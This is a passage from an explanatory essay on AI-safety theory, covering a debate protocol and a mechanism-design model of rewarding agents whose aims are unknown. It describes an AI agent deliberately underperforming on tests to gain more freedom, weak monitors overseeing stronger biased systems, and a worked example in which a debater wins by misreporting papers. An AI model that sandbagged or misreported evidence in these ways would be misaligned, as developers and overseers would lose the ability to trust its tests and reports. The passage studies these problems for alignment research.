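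Li and colleagues' protocol leaves similar room for steering. It penalises Alice for false sub-claims and fragile arguments, but she can still choose among several sound ways of splitting a claim.

### Rewarding agents whose aims are unknown

Li and colleagues assume that a debater wants to win. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) instead assume that an AI agent has its own aims in addition to any reward, and that the designer knows neither its aims nor its abilities. The agent in their model can hide an ability by underperforming on a test, but can't fake one it lacks.

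This asymmetry affects how much a developer can learn by testing a system before deciding what to let it do. If more capable systems have smaller biases, the developer can do as well as if it knew each system's ability and bias. If more capable systems have larger biases, testing is useless, because a capable system can perform like a weak one whenever that would give it more freedom. The developer then does best by giving every system the same permissions.

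Bergemann and colleagues also show how to set two biased agents against each other. Their method applies to a variant of the damages case from the economics of expert advice, in which two experts know that the right award is 0.40. One wants 0.05 more and the other wants 0.05 less. Each proposes an award and cares only about how close that proposal is to the award it wants. The court knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not their size. It fines each expert 4.5 times the square of the gap between their proposals.

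The experts then propose 0.405 and 0.395, instead of 0.45 and 0.35 without a fine. The fine moves both proposals equally toward each other, and because the experts' opposing interests balance around the right award, the proposals end up close to it, one on each side. By raising the fine, the court can bring both proposals as close to the right award as it likes.

If the court is wrong about the biases, the same fine can hide the error. Suppose the second expert actually wants an award only 0.01 lower than the right one. The experts then propose 0.423 and 0.417, which are both too high but almost agree. Without the fine, they would have proposed 0.45 and 0.39, and the wider gap would at least have given the court a reason for doubt. Bergemann and colleagues can handle unequal biases as long as the designer knows how one depends on the other. They acknowledge that real biases may not be related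 in this way, and leave open which rewards would then be best.

Another of their results uses what agents believe about each other. If different kinds of agents hold different beliefs about their counterparts, and the designer knows which kind holds which beliefs, it can reward each agent for reports that predict the others' reports well. If these rewards are free and unlimited, they can outweigh any private aim and produce whatever behaviour the designer wants. This is a theoretical benchmark, because a real developer's rewards are limited and cannot sway a deceiver that values one false verdict more than everything training can offer.

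The last case resembles a weak AI judge in charge of a stronger expert. A monitor can see how biased the stronger system is but has a bias of its own, so giving it more power helps only if its own bias causes less error than the stronger system's. Suppose the monitor is biased toward actions that are 0.1 too high, while the stronger system is either unbiased or biased toward actions that are 0.3 too high. If the monitor can set any reward, it makes the stronger system choose actions that are 0.1 too high in both cases. If it can only approve or reject the system, it approves in both cases, and the error is either 0 or 0.3. Approval alone gives the human a lower average squared error when the stronger system is biased less than one time in nine.

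Limiting the monitor's choice of rewards can keep its bias from affecting the outcome. The monitor must choose from the human's list, which has one reward scheme for each bias the stronger system might have. If the monitor picks the wrong scheme, the stronger system sometimes gains by taking an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. The monitor therefore does best by choosing honestly, and the stronger system then does what the human wants. The proof assumes that the monitor sees the stronger system's bias perfectly and that the monitor's own bias has a known limit. In practice, an honest mistake by the monitor could trigger the extreme action, which would be a serious drawback.

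### The conditions for dominance

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, with the small qualification about Bob, when all of these conditions hold:

- The true answer has a supporting argument that stays within the sensitivity limit at every level.
- Alice can find that argument and answer all its sub-claims correctly.
- People can tell whether the sub-claims, combined under the agreed rule, really settle the claim.
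- The judge is right about the basic claims at the end, including those a dishonest debater would choose.
- The developer can afford enough runs to make lying unprofitable, a number that grows in proportion to ρ*ᵈ*.
- Each debater cares more about winning than about getting a false answer accepted.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the verdict and not what else the judge comes to believe.

The requirement that Alice know the answers prevents arguments from counting as stable too easily. Irving explained the problem when discussing prover-estimator debate, which has a similar requirement. Without it, one could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it always had plenty of independent evidence. Every argument would then count as stable, but Alice would be unable to answer the new sub-claims.

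When the sensitivity condition fails, the rules can reward lying. Suppose Alice's claim is true, exactly 50 of 99 papers support it, and she has no other argument. If she reports this honestly, she exceeds a limit of 4 and loses at once. If she falsely lists 16 more papers as supporting it, she reports 66 of 99 and stays within the limit. In a debate with one level, Bob has only a 24% chance of drawing one of the papers she misreported, so she wins about three runs in four.
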